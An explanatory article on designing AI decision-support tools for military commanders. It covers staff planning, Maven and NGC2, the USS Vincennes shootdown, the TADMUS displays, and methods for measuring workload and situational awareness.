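# User-centred design of AI decision support for military commanders

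## What military decision-support systems do

A military decision-support system is software that informs or advises decision-makers in a headquarters but does not carry out their decisions. It may gather reports and plot them on a map, pick out the few that look urgent, calculate travel times, propose a plan or draft an order. Armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how early systems followed decision trees that experts wrote by hand, whereas developers now train systems on data, so that one model can recognise a tank in drone video while another sifts intercepted radio traffic.

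User-centred design builds these systems around the people who will use them. Designers study the users and their work, define what the users need, build something, test it with them and repeat the process. Staff officers work while tired and short of time, with information that is partly wrong. A program that displays only accurate information can still leave them worse informed if it shows too much at once or does not indicate what information is missing.

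### One decision, from report to order

Suppose a brigade has sent twelve trucks of ammunition to a battalion at the front. In twenty minutes the convoy will reach a turn-off. The short road ahead would save an hour and a half, but no drone or patrol has checked it since yesterday. The long road runs through a town, and a drone crew found it clear this morning. The battalion will run short of ammunition in about three hours. Someone at brigade headquarters has to decide which road the trucks take.

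The US Army teaches its staffs a seven-step method for such problems, the Military Decision Making Process. *The Future of Collaborative Human-Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making for Mission Planning* (Kase, Hung and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps. The staff receives the mission and works out how much time it has, then analyses the mission, listing critical facts and assumptions. Next it develops candidate plans, called courses of action. It wargames each one against what the enemy might do, compares them and takes them to the commander for approval. Finally, it writes the order. The full process takes days or weeks. Decisions about a convoy have to be made sooner, so the officers on duty run through much the same sequence in a few minutes, mostly by talking to each other.

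A headquarters first receives reports on the trucks' positions, the battalion's ammunition state and the drone schedule, along with a patrol's note from yesterday about fresh digging near a culvert on the short road. Many headquarters hold this information in separate systems, and the US Department of War describes soldiers relaying it by hand from one screen to another, which is slow and causes errors. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir and used by US forces and NATO, puts such feeds on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, US Central Command's installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, has estimated that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it.

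The staff then interprets the information. Computer-vision models search live video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and analysts confirm or reject the label. In the convoy case, the software might box a parked truck beside the culvert, and the intelligence officer would have to judge whether it belongs to a farmer or to someone burying a bomb. Even if the model is accurate, a map that plots only detections can mislead, because a road that nobody has scanned looks the same as one that somebody scanned and found empty.

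Once the staff has some picture of the situation, it compares options. The trucks can carry on, take the detour, or halt for forty minutes while a drone flies over the short road. The arithmetic is easy, and a program will do it faster and more reliably than a tired captain. Maven already compares options for air strikes. After a user picks a target, it ranks the available aircraft or weapons by time, distance and fuel. Newer tools built on large language models also draft whole plans.

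The arithmetic is rarely the hard part of the decision, though. *Decision Support Systems* (Tolk and Kunde, 2010), a paper on studies for the German defence ministry, uses a NATO classification of decisions. In a simple decision, "to know is to decide". If the bridge on the short road cannot bear a loaded truck, the trucks take the other road. An automatable decision has the same form, but the deciding fact is not yet known, as in "If the drone finds the road clear, go". Here a machine can at least keep people from missing the moment to act. Complex decisions belong to the commander, such as whether to stop twelve trucks in the open, and take the drone away from another unit that wants it, to learn whether the road is safe. Tolk and Kunde observe that analytical methods help most with routine decisions under known conditions, while commanders most need help with unique decisions under deep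 uncertainty.

More computing power has not removed that mismatch, because part of it comes from what is being predicted. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about people. A program can forecast the convoy's arrival time well, but it has no comparable basis for forecasting an ambush, because data on combat are scarce and the enemy tries to deceive whoever collects them. CSET calls the uncertainty in questions like "What will the enemy do?" irreducible. Displaying the arrival time and the ambush risk in the same font, to the same decimal place, may lead a commander to trust them equally.

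The commander then chooses an option. Software has no formal part in this step, but the display has already influenced the choice by fixing which options appeared, in what order and under what labels. Wood and colleagues list this framing effect among the basic problems of decision support, along with automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking or to miss what it omits.

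The last step is to send the order. Maven users can task a strike from the same screen where they compared the options, then watch the result through the same feeds. The US Army is building something similar for its own formations in Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a programme that replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with shared data. In the convoy example, the drivers, the battalion and the drone crew would all receive the new route at the same time, without anyone having to copy out a grid reference.

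### How this differs from an autonomous weapon

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. In the earlier example of the truck by the culvert, a decision-support system marks the truck, perhaps recommends an attack drone, and waits for a person to act. An autonomous munition patrolling that stretch of road could identify the truck as hostile and destroy it without anyone confirming the choice. Wood and colleagues discuss such weapons separately, including those that act alone only in the last moments after losing their radio link, and argue that objections to one type of military AI often fail to transfer to another. Much of the concern with autonomous weapons is what the machine will do unsupervised, whereas with decision support it is what people do with the advice.

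The line between decision support and automation is harder to draw in a busy headquarters than on paper. Tolk and Kunde were content for decision support to "take over" simple and automatable decisions, which goes beyond advising. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI for NATO's Maven team, goes further in SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. He says that in future land warfare machines must exchange data directly, and "the human can only get involved when they have to". He adds that people must keep enough control to change the outcome if the fight goes badly. A system defined as decision support is closer to automation in practice if an officer approves every recommendation within seconds.

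### Cognitive load and situational awareness

Nearly all the research on these systems draws on two ideas from psychology, and people in the field often talk as if improving one also improves the other.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited attention and working memory. Intrinsic load comes from how many things the task requires a person to hold in mind at once. The convoy decision has a fair amount of it, because the road, the ammunition, the drone and the time available all affect each other. Extraneous load comes from how the tools and information are arranged, such as when someone has to look up the drone schedule in another program or retype coordinates. The psychologist John Sweller and colleagues developed the distinction for classroom teaching, and it carries over well to military decisions. Better design can remove extraneous load, but intrinsic load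 falls only if somebody changes the task, for instance by handing part of it to another officer or to a machine.

Situational awareness has a standard definition from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divides it into three levels:

- **Perception** is noticing what matters. The duty officer sees where the convoy is and sees that the last scan of the short road is a day old.
- **Comprehension** is understanding what it means. A day-old scan says little about the road now, and the patrol's note about digging makes that gap more serious.
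- **Projection** is working out what happens next. In twenty minutes the trucks will pass the turn-off, and the detour will then cost far more time.

An officer can do well at one level and fail at the next. For example, an officer may perceive the facts, reading the scan time correctly, but misunderstand them by taking the empty map as a sign of safety.

Shared situational awareness is the degree to which team members hold the same correct understanding of the things they all need to know. The intelligence officer does not need to know about the trucks' fuel, but the intelligence and logistics officers both need to know that nobody has scanned the short road. If both believe that the road is clear, they agree but have no shared awareness on that point, because the belief is unfounded. A common operational picture, the display of forces, terrain and events that several staff sections see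 together, does not guarantee shared awareness, because two people can read the same map differently.

The U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* lists reducing "cognitive burdens" among the benefits of NGC2. This is a sensible aim, but it can backfire. For example, a logistics sergeant might telephone the intelligence section every hour to ask which roads the drones have covered, then type the answers into a table. This work is clearly extraneous load. If a new system imports the scan times and colours the roads automatically, the sergeant can stop calling and has attention to spare. But the calls also kept the sergeant roughly aware of which roads had been scanned and when. Without them, if the feed freezes and yesterday's green stays on the screen, the sergeant has no memory to check it against. Automation researchers call this being "out of the loop".

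Some systems already spare soldiers the work of retyping data. Soldier Systems Daily quotes Sergeant Major Kenneth Alexander, of the 25th Infantry Division's artillery, as saying that passing fire-mission data directly between machines is "taking out the element of human error". It surely removes typing errors, which in artillery can kill the wrong people. Alexander also expects soldiers to spend the freed attention on decisions. They may, but a reduction in routine work does not show that they do, so researchers measure workload and situational awareness with different instruments.

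The same caution applies to the best-known productivity figure for Maven. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. CSIS concludes that Maven speeds up targeting without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but the evidence it gives is about output, staffing and speed. Twenty people doing the work of 2,000 cannot each know as much about every target as the larger staff knew collectively, and the figures do not show whether they know enough.

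A designer could remove the telephone calls and typing but preserve the knowledge people gain from them, for example by showing the age of the last scan on the displayed road and making it obvious when a feed is stale. Designers need a method for identifying which chores provide such knowledge.

### The design cycle

The international standard for user-centred design is ISO 9241-210, which calls it "human-centred design". Under the standard, the design team plans the work and then carries out four activities. It studies the context of use (the users, their tasks and where they work), specifies what the users require, produces a design, and evaluates the design against those requirements. If the team finds a problem during evaluation, it returns to whichever activity went wrong. The team involves users throughout.

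For the convoy, designers might sit through a night shift and notice how often someone asks when a road was last checked. They would then require that an officer can tell, within a few seconds, how old the latest scan of any stretch of road is. Suppose their first design shades old scans grey, and half the officers in a simulated convoy take grey to mean that the road is closed. The designers would drop the shading but keep the requirement.

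When the 25th Infantry Division received a version of NGC2 that gathered the Army's separate data on one display, soldiers found thousands of data objects on it and no way to control the flow. "You just either got it all or got nothing," Lieutenant Colonel Adam Brinkman told Defense One (2026), and the developers began work on a fix. The US government's audit office, GAO, found in *Army Modernization* (2026) that the Army gathers user feedback at regular field tests, and that this broadly matches what leading companies do. The quick response speaks well of the programme, but the soldiers discovered the problem while evaluating a working prototype. The time to study how much a staff section can take in at once is the start of the cycle, when corrections cost less.

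### What is in use in late 2026

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to the Pentagon official James Mazol (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Much of the growth came with the war against Iran, in which, by the Pentagon's account, Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Every US combatant command uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, and the Pentagon is extending it from intelligence and operations to logistics, force readiness and budgets. On 1 October the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands it covers (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*).

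NATO runs its own version of the Maven Smart System on its own servers. According to NATO (2026), the system reached full technical operational capability on 22 June, with clearance for use on classified networks. Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* dates the press release to 30 June, but some later accounts, including Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I*, place the announcement in August, when NATO's Joint Warfare Centre carried the story. SIGNAL Media reports that the system has more than 10,000 users, though officers with access do not necessarily use it. In Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, Colonel Arnel David, who directs the NATO team, complains of fellow officers whose attitude is "I'm just gonna stick with the PowerPoint".

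NGC2 is at an earlier stage. It has four layers: radios and satellite links, computing hardware, a shared data store, and the applications that soldiers see. A ten-month prototype phase ended in July 2026 with a test in the Californian desert that involved about 10,000 soldiers. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) found that front-line troops valued the live location tracking and some of the AI applications, but reported overheated equipment, dropped connections and applications that did not display all the data they needed. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "functional but not optimized" in U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). I Corps, which oversees troops across the Indo-Pacific, is next. Its commander said in October that finishing there by the end of fiscal 2027 depends on money (Ceder, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds,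 commander says*, 2026). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found no detailed schedule showing which units would receive the system in which year.

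## Finding out what commanders need

Commanders give incomplete answers when asked what they need. Experienced officers do much of their work by habit, and they leave out what they no longer notice doing. Some describe the procedure in the manual rather than what they do. Designers therefore use cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what people notice, remember and decide during a job. The main ones are observation, interviews about past incidents and goal-directed task analysis.

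### Watching, interviewing and breaking down goals

An observer sits with a staff section through a shift or an exercise and records who asks whom for what, how long each answer takes, and what people write on paper because the software has no place for it. A night of observation could show, for example, that a logistics sergeant calls every hour about drone coverage, and the observer could then ask what the sergeant does with the answers. But dangerous moments are rare, so the observer will probably miss them, and watching an officer stare silently at a screen reveals little about what the officer is thinking.

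Interviews about past incidents fill some of that gap. In the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s, the interviewer asks an experienced person to choose a difficult incident in which their judgement mattered. The person tells the story once without interruption. The two then build a timeline and mark the points where the person's understanding changed or a choice arose. At each point the interviewer asks what the person saw and heard, what it brought to mind, what they expected to happen next and what else they considered. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as "What if the aircraft had answered the radio?" or "What would a novice have missed?"

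Kaempf, Wolf and Miller (1993) used this method in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center* to study air-defence officers on a cruiser with Aegis, the US Navy's system of radar, computers and missiles. They wanted to identify the decisions the officers make, the strategies they use and the cues they rely on.

Mica Endsley's goal-directed task analysis starts from a goal instead of an incident. The analyst asks experts what they are trying to achieve, breaks the goal into the decisions it depends on, and lists the information each decision requires at Endsley's three levels of perception, comprehension and projection. The analyst keeps existing screens out of the discussion to find out what information people need, regardless of how they currently get it.

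A ship's captain, for example, may have the goal of protecting the ship without shooting at anyone harmless. One thing the captain must decide is whether an approaching aircraft is about to attack. For perception, the captain needs to know its altitude, speed, course and distance, the identification code it transmits, and whether it has answered the radio. Comprehension means understanding what it is doing, for instance whether it is climbing or descending and whether it is keeping to an airliner's route. Projection means predicting when it will be close enough to fire.

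*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) reports that naval officers generally do not treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and worry more about one below 10,000. Between those altitudes, the direction of change matters more than a single reading, because a climbing aircraft may be an airliner that has just taken off, while a descending one may be starting an attack. Consoles of the time showed altitude as a number, so to notice a descent an officer had to remember, for example, that contact 7022 had been at 14,000 feet a minute earlier, read 10,000 now and subtract, while checking two or three other aircraft in the same minute.

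The system should therefore let an officer see whether a selected aircraft is climbing, level or descending without remembering an earlier figure or asking a colleague. Designers can test this requirement, and it doesn't prescribe a particular display. Either an arrow or a line tracing the aircraft's altitude over the last few minutes would meet it.

### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled service to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. Seven minutes later two missiles from the Vincennes hit the plane, killing everyone aboard, about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight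 655* (Fogarty, 1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes, which contradicted it on several points.

| What members of the crew believed | What the ship's system recorded |
|---|---|
| The aircraft sent a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters | It sent only the code that the Bandar Abbas tower had assigned to it |
| It was descending, and was at about 7,800 feet | It climbed throughout, and was above 12,000 feet when the captain turned the firing key |
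| It was flying at about 445 knots | It was flying at about 380 knots |
| It had veered off the airliners' route to attack | It stayed inside the 20-mile-wide air corridor, a little over three miles from the centre line |

The false code probably came from the way the equipment worked. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the device that reads identification codes kept receiving signals from Bandar Abbas until someone redirected it by hand. It could have picked up the code of a military aircraft parked there. The operator announced an F-14, and the crew continued to treat the airliner as one.

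The altitude error is harder to explain. The captain's large screens, four panels each 42 inches square, could not show altitude, which appeared only as a figure on small read-outs at the consoles. A petty officer called out over the voice circuit that the aircraft was descending when his own read-out would have shown it climbing. Fogarty thought the petty officer might have mixed up altitude and distance, or read out distances that his listeners took for altitudes. The captain's adviser on air threats had a read-out directly in front of him but did not check it, and testified, "I had no reason to doubt them."

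Navy medical experts thought that stress had contributed, along with "scenario fulfillment", the report's term for unconsciously bending new evidence to fit a story one already believes. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark the year before. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of the threat, and he spent most of that time watching the gunboats. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors thought the same aircraft was a pilgrim flight, and their captain judged it no threat.

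The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about whether a better display would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the mistaken report that the plane was descending "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since the plane was still approaching, still silent and possibly hostile. He nevertheless wanted engineers to look at putting "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe himself had repeated the mistake in his first public account, saying that the plane was diving outside its normal corridor.

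The tapes also show the risk of relying on interviews. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The aircraft did pass through that altitude, but 33 seconds after the missile struck, as it fell into the sea. Nothing suggests that he was lying. A designer with only his account would have had a vivid, detailed description with events in the wrong order. Where recordings exist, researchers should check interviews against them.

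### How experts recognise a situation

The textbook way to make a decision is to list the options, score each against weighted criteria and choose the one with the highest total. Army staffs do something similar when they compare courses of action in the Army's seven-step planning process. In *Naturalistic Decision Making* (2008), Klein describes a research movement that began in the 1980s by asking how people make hard decisions with little time and unclear goals. Its researchers concluded that experience plays the central role, by letting people categorise a situation quickly.

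Klein's recognition-primed decision model describes how experienced people make decisions. They notice features that resemble earlier cases, which brings to mind realistic goals, cues to watch, what should happen next, and an action that worked before. In a familiar case, they take that action. In a less familiar one, they first imagine carrying it out and look for what could go wrong. If they find a flaw, they adjust the plan, and if they can't fix it, they consider the next most typical response. They rarely compare two options directly.

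The Aegis study gives some support for this. Hutchins and colleagues recount that analysts found 183 decisions in 14 real incidents. Of these, 103 were judgements about what was going on, and officers reached about 87 percent of them by matching features to past experience and the rest by building a story that tied awkward facts together. The other 80 decisions concerned what to do, and officers generated and compared several options in only 5 percent of these cases. These figures depend on coding by analysts who were already working within Klein's approach, and officers may never mention alternatives they briefly consider and drop. Even so, the gap is large enough that a display built only to rank options would miss most of what these officers were doing.

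Recognition can also go wrong, as it did on the Vincennes. The crew identified the aircraft as an Iranian fighter within a minute or two. On Klein's account, people should reconsider when an expectation is broken, and this aircraft kept climbing towards 13,000 feet, which an attacker would not be expected to do. Fogarty found that the altitudes reaching the captain were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, but the aircraft was still labelled an F-14. The false reports of a descent came only in roughly the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, and they fitted what the crew already believed.

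### The TADMUS displays and their trial

The US Navy responded to the shootdown with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers first measured how officers performed with existing equipment. Six pairs, each a commanding officer and a tactical action officer (the captain's deputy for running the fight), worked through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes each. The scenarios contained 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest, plus background traffic. Hutchins and colleagues report an average of 14 tactically significant errors, with a range from nine to 22. The officers took only about half the actions that the rules of engagement required. They forgot whether they had warned an aircraft, confused one contact with another and missed changes of course.

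The team then designed displays to address those failures. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a side view that plots an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship. The view also shows the aircraft's past path and the range of both sides' weapons. A summary panel uses an arrow to show whether the aircraft is climbing, level or descending. Another panel lists the actions the ship's orders call for, when to take them and which ones the crew has already taken. The designers chose not to filter the data heavily and left as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

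One module, called Basis for Assessment, addresses mistaken recognition directly. It lists the evidence for and against the current view of an aircraft, what remains unknown, and what an officer must assume to accept that view. To treat an aircraft as a threat, for example, the officer may have to assume that it is carrying a weapon. Seeing that assumption written down might lead the officer to send a friendly aircraft to look.

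Eight teams of experienced officers tested a prototype of the system. Each team played two scenarios on ordinary consoles and two with the prototype added. At set moments the researchers asked them which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not late, when the danger may have been obvious anyway. They were also significantly more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats. They spent less time passing basic data to each other by voice and asked fewer questions about speed, altitude and electronic signals. The officers rated the system's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7.

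This is better evidence than most military displays get, but it has gaps. The prototype supplemented the normal consoles, so some of the gain may have come from the extra screen space. The researchers tested all the modules together, so nobody can tell which ones helped. The abstract states that the system lowered workload, but the paper reports no workload measurements.

A bigger gap is that Morrison and colleagues give no count of mistaken attacks with and without the prototype, even though the programme exists because a crew mistook an airliner for a threat and attacked it. The trial shows that officers defended themselves sooner. The evidence that the prototype would prevent mistaken attacks is that officers rated Basis for Assessment highly for that purpose. A captain who recognises threats faster may also be quicker to mistake harmless aircraft for threats, and only a trial that scores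 both missed threats and mistaken attacks can show whether that happens.

### Recent design studies

Designers still work in much the same way, but AI is now one of the possible remedies. For *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Situation Awareness for AEW&C Operators*, Bung Tidblom and Jansson (2021) at Chalmers University of Technology worked with the manufacturer Saab to study two roles on airborne early warning and control (AEW&C) aircraft, which carry a long-range radar and a team of operators. The fighter controller guides friendly jets, and the surveillance operator manages the sensors and identifies what they detect.

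They interviewed operators, took part in simulator sessions and broke the work down into tasks and subtasks. From this they identified seven categories of problem with situational awareness for the fighter controller and six for the surveillance operator. They considered where AI might help only after identifying these problems, and developed four ideas for each role. Of the eight ideas, they judged four to be the most promising: a tool for translating speech, one that recognises aircraft formations, one that detects abnormal behaviour, and a timeline.

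The thesis also offers designers guidelines in three phases, which cover planning whether and where to use AI, designing how it is built and presented, and evaluating the result. Bung Tidblom and Jansson tested the guidelines by applying them to their own concepts. This is a fair test of whether designers can use the guidelines, but weaker evidence that operators would end up better informed, because the same people wrote and applied the guidelines.

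Okkonen, Hakulinen and colleagues, a Finnish team, have also studied fighter controllers. Their paper, *Design for AI-enhanced operator information ergonomics in a time-critical environment*, lists questions that a controller should be able to answer at each level of awareness, such as what altitude the enemy aircraft are flying at, which friendly aircraft they are engaging, and how long the friendly aircraft have before they must defend themselves. The list is close to what a goal-directed task analysis would produce. In their proposed display, the controller wears virtual-reality goggles that show a three-dimensional view, and AI highlights the most important aircraft. The TADMUS designers faced a similar need but chose a flat map, because officers can locate a contact on it quickly and precisely, and kept the three-dimensional view as an option. A good list of needs evidently does not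 settle how to design the display. The Finnish team has planned a trial to compare the two views, but its paper lists lower cognitive load and better awareness only as expected outcomes.

*Design Considerations for Augmented Reality Supported Tactical Decision Making Systems* (Smarr, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the principles of TADMUS to augmented reality, in which a headset overlays information on the user's view of the real world. It concentrates on alerts and suggests sorting them into tiers. Alerts are a sensible place to start, because the TADMUS officers found the text-based list of alerts among the harder parts of the prototype to use, and an alert floating in front of someone's eyes is harder to ignore than one at the edge of a monitor. This is a short design paper that draws on earlier literature, and it will take a trial to find out whether tiered alerts help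 an officer under pressure or hide something the officer needs to see.

### Where needs studies go wrong

Users often ask for more than they can use. The TADMUS officers wanted a longer list of contacts and more control over what each screen displayed. Morrison and colleagues took this as a sign that officers judge each aircraft in the context of the others. They may be right, but an officer who once lacked a fact at a bad moment is also likely to want it on every screen afterwards. *Advancing clinical decision support using lessons from outside of healthcare*, a review that covers defence systems among others, advises designers to push only key information to users and let them pull up the rest. It also warns that expert opinion is often less reliable than people assume and depends heavily on how researchers elicit it. Designers can test a request by asking which decision the item would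 change, or by removing the item in a simulation and seeing whether anyone decides worse.

Theory is no more reliable than commanders' requests as a guide to what they need. The first TADMUS prototype had a module of coloured squares that showed how closely an aircraft matched the profile of a known threat. Officers relied heavily on matching features, so in theory they should have favoured the module. They disliked it and did not use it as intended, so the designers dropped it.

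Designers can also easily study the wrong person. TADMUS designed for the captain and the tactical action officer, but the captain of the Vincennes seldom used his own read-out. He relied on operators who, he said, could read one better than he could. An altitude arrow on his screen would have helped only if he had looked away from the gunboats. He had also moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him and left a less experienced one in that officer's old post, which in Crist's view removed a double check on the reports. A study of the captain's information needs could easily have missed this organisational problem. Staff produce much of what people call the commander's picture, so designers need to follow a report from the person who first reads it to the person who acts on it.

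Some needs will not come up in any interview. Shattuck and Lewis Miller note that the US Army built parts of Klein's approach into its 2003 command manual, but they criticise it for concentrating on people and paying too little attention to the technology around them. In the case of the false F-14, for example, the operator could not have told anyone that his equipment was still picking up signals from Bandar Abbas, because he did not know, and technical specialists had to work it out from the data.

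Senior commanders are also hard to recruit for studies. The TADMUS researchers recruited only six pairs of officers for one experiment and eight teams for another, and these were people who fight a single ship. There are far fewer corps commanders, and they have little time to work through timelines and what-if questions. Design teams therefore tend to make do with deputies, staff-college students and retired officers. Retired officers have the most time and often the best stories, but these come from earlier wars.

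Commanders' needs change with the enemy and the place. Fogarty found that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean, whereas more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf. Recognising a situation from experience has the same weakness, because it depends on the new situation resembling old ones. An officer who learned the job against insurgents with roadside bombs may have no pattern for a mass drone attack, or a misleading one.

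A decision support tool can run into as much trouble when its users change as when the enemy does. The review of decision support outside healthcare describes extending a niche tool to other groups of users as a significant jump, to be made only after studying how the new users work and what data they have. The Pentagon is now making that jump with Maven. Logistics officers look for different things on a map than targeting officers do, and someone has to observe them at work, including on the night shift, to find out what those things are.

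## Measuring cognitive load and situational awareness

New military systems are often required to improve situational awareness. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) reports that the people who test these systems under realistic conditions have no standard way of measuring it, so methods vary between programmes and some are poor. Claims about cognitive load can have even less evidence behind them. The TADMUS team, for example, reported that its displays lowered workload but published no measurements.

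### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

The usual questionnaire for cognitive load is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s through more than 40 experiments. After a task, a person rates six things on scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The person then sees all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from 0 to 5.

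Overall workload = sum of (weight × rating) ÷ 15

Suppose the duty officer who had to choose a road for the ammunition convoy fills in the questionnaire afterwards.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 85 | 4 | 340 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 55 | 1 | 55 |
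| Total | 340 | 15 | 1,085 |

The weighted score is 1,085 ÷ 15, or 72.3. The plain average of the six ratings is lower, at 56.7, largely because it gives a sixth of the weight to physical demand, which the officer considered irrelevant.

Researchers often skip the weights, sometimes to save time, according to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025). The paper also cites researchers who consider the weights redundant because weighted and unweighted scores correlated highly in some cases. But correlated scores can still lead to different design choices. If a new display cut this officer's rating for either mental demand or frustration by 20 points, the unweighted score would fall by 3.3. The weighted score would fall by 6.7 for mental demand but only 1.3 for frustration.

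*Weight watchers*, by Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, describes the weights as a step for cases where researchers do not assume that the six dimensions matter about equally. The weights are crude, though, because choosing between pairs records which source of load mattered more but not by how much. No dimension can win more than five of the 15 comparisons, so mental demand can never make up more than a third of the total weight, even in a job that is entirely mental.

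The performance scale can cause a different error, because it runs from good to poor, so a high number means a bad performance. According to NASA's manual, this has confused people. If the duty officer read it backwards and marked 60 instead of 40, the overall score would rise from 72.3 to 75.0.

HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of research questionnaires, reports that the original work tested the questionnaire's validity. It found no measure of reliability (how consistent the scores are) and no test of whether the six scales fit together statistically as intended. People also disagree about what workload is. According to the manual, some judge it by time pressure, while others assume it was low if they did well. A score of 72 therefore does not mark a dangerous level of workload. The questionnaire is most useful for comparing the same officers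 doing the same work with two different displays.

Officers can't easily stop to fill in forms during a busy shift. NASA's manual suggests playing back a video of the work afterwards and pausing after each segment for ratings. In two simulations, ratings given this way correlated highly with ratings the same people had given at the time.

### Secondary tasks and signals from the body

Another way to measure cognitive load is to give the officer a small extra job, such as acknowledging routine radio checks, and time the responses. As the main task takes up more attention, the responses slow down or stop. This measures spare capacity while the officer is working and doesn't depend on memory or candour. However, the extra job adds to the load, and an officer who decides that radio checks are important may answer them promptly and neglect the main task.

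Physiological measures don require the officer to do anything extra. Pupils widen with mental effort, and an eye tracker can record this continuously. They also widen in dim light, so an officer who looks from a bright map to a dark night-vision video may appear to be thinking harder. Heart rate rises with mental effort, but also with fear and physical exertion, and it takes time to settle, so it is a poor measure of effort during short tasks. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, measures cognitive load more directly but is awkward to use on people who are walking and talking.

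Researchers have also tried to infer situational awareness from physiological signals. Zhang, Yang and colleagues reviewed studies that compared these signals with direct measures of awareness in *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*. How often and how long people looked at things correlated with awareness, but pupil size and blink rate did not. Even the evidence on looking is inconsistent, since only four of ten studies that paused the task to test what people knew found a significant correlation with any eye measure. All three EEG studies found a correlation, which is promising but rests on very little data.

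Physiological signals such as heart rate can be ambiguous. In two of three studies of display design, people's hearts beat faster when they used the displays that gave them better awareness. An engineer who took a rising heart rate as a sign of overload might have rejected those displays. Eye tracking is also limited, because it records where people look but not how they interpret what they see.

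### Testing what people know

The most direct way to measure situational awareness is to ask people questions with right answers. In Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers stop a simulation at random moments, blank the screens, ask about the situation and then resume the simulation. They take the questions from a goal-directed task analysis and check the answers against what was true in the simulation. In the convoy scenario, they might ask when anyone last scanned the short road (perception), whether that scan shows the road is clear now (comprehension) and when the trucks will reach the turn-off (projection).

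*Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* (Buchler, Fitzhugh et al., 2016) analyses a two-week exercise that used SAGAT to test the staffs of a US division and two brigades, one American and one British. Twice a day, about eight questions appeared on each person's screen, such as whether they had troops in contact and what kind of target the enemy would attack within two hours. Everyone received the same questions whatever their job, so a low score could mean that an officer was badly informed or that the questions fell outside the officer's job.

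Some questions have several correct answers, and an officer could score well by naming everything. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, used a scoring rule that prevents this. The score is the number of items in both the correct list and the person's list, divided by the number in either. If three roads are unscanned and an officer names two of them plus one that a drone has scanned, the score is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. An officer who names all ten roads on the map scores 0.3. For projection questions, the study gave one point if a person's answer fitted their stated reason, so a sensible-sounding forecast could earn the point even if it turned out wrong.

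SAGAT tests what people remember, so an officer who knows where to find the scan times but hasn't memorised them loses marks once the screens go blank. The questions may also draw attention to things the officer had overlooked. SAGAT can't be used during a real operation because it requires pausing the task.

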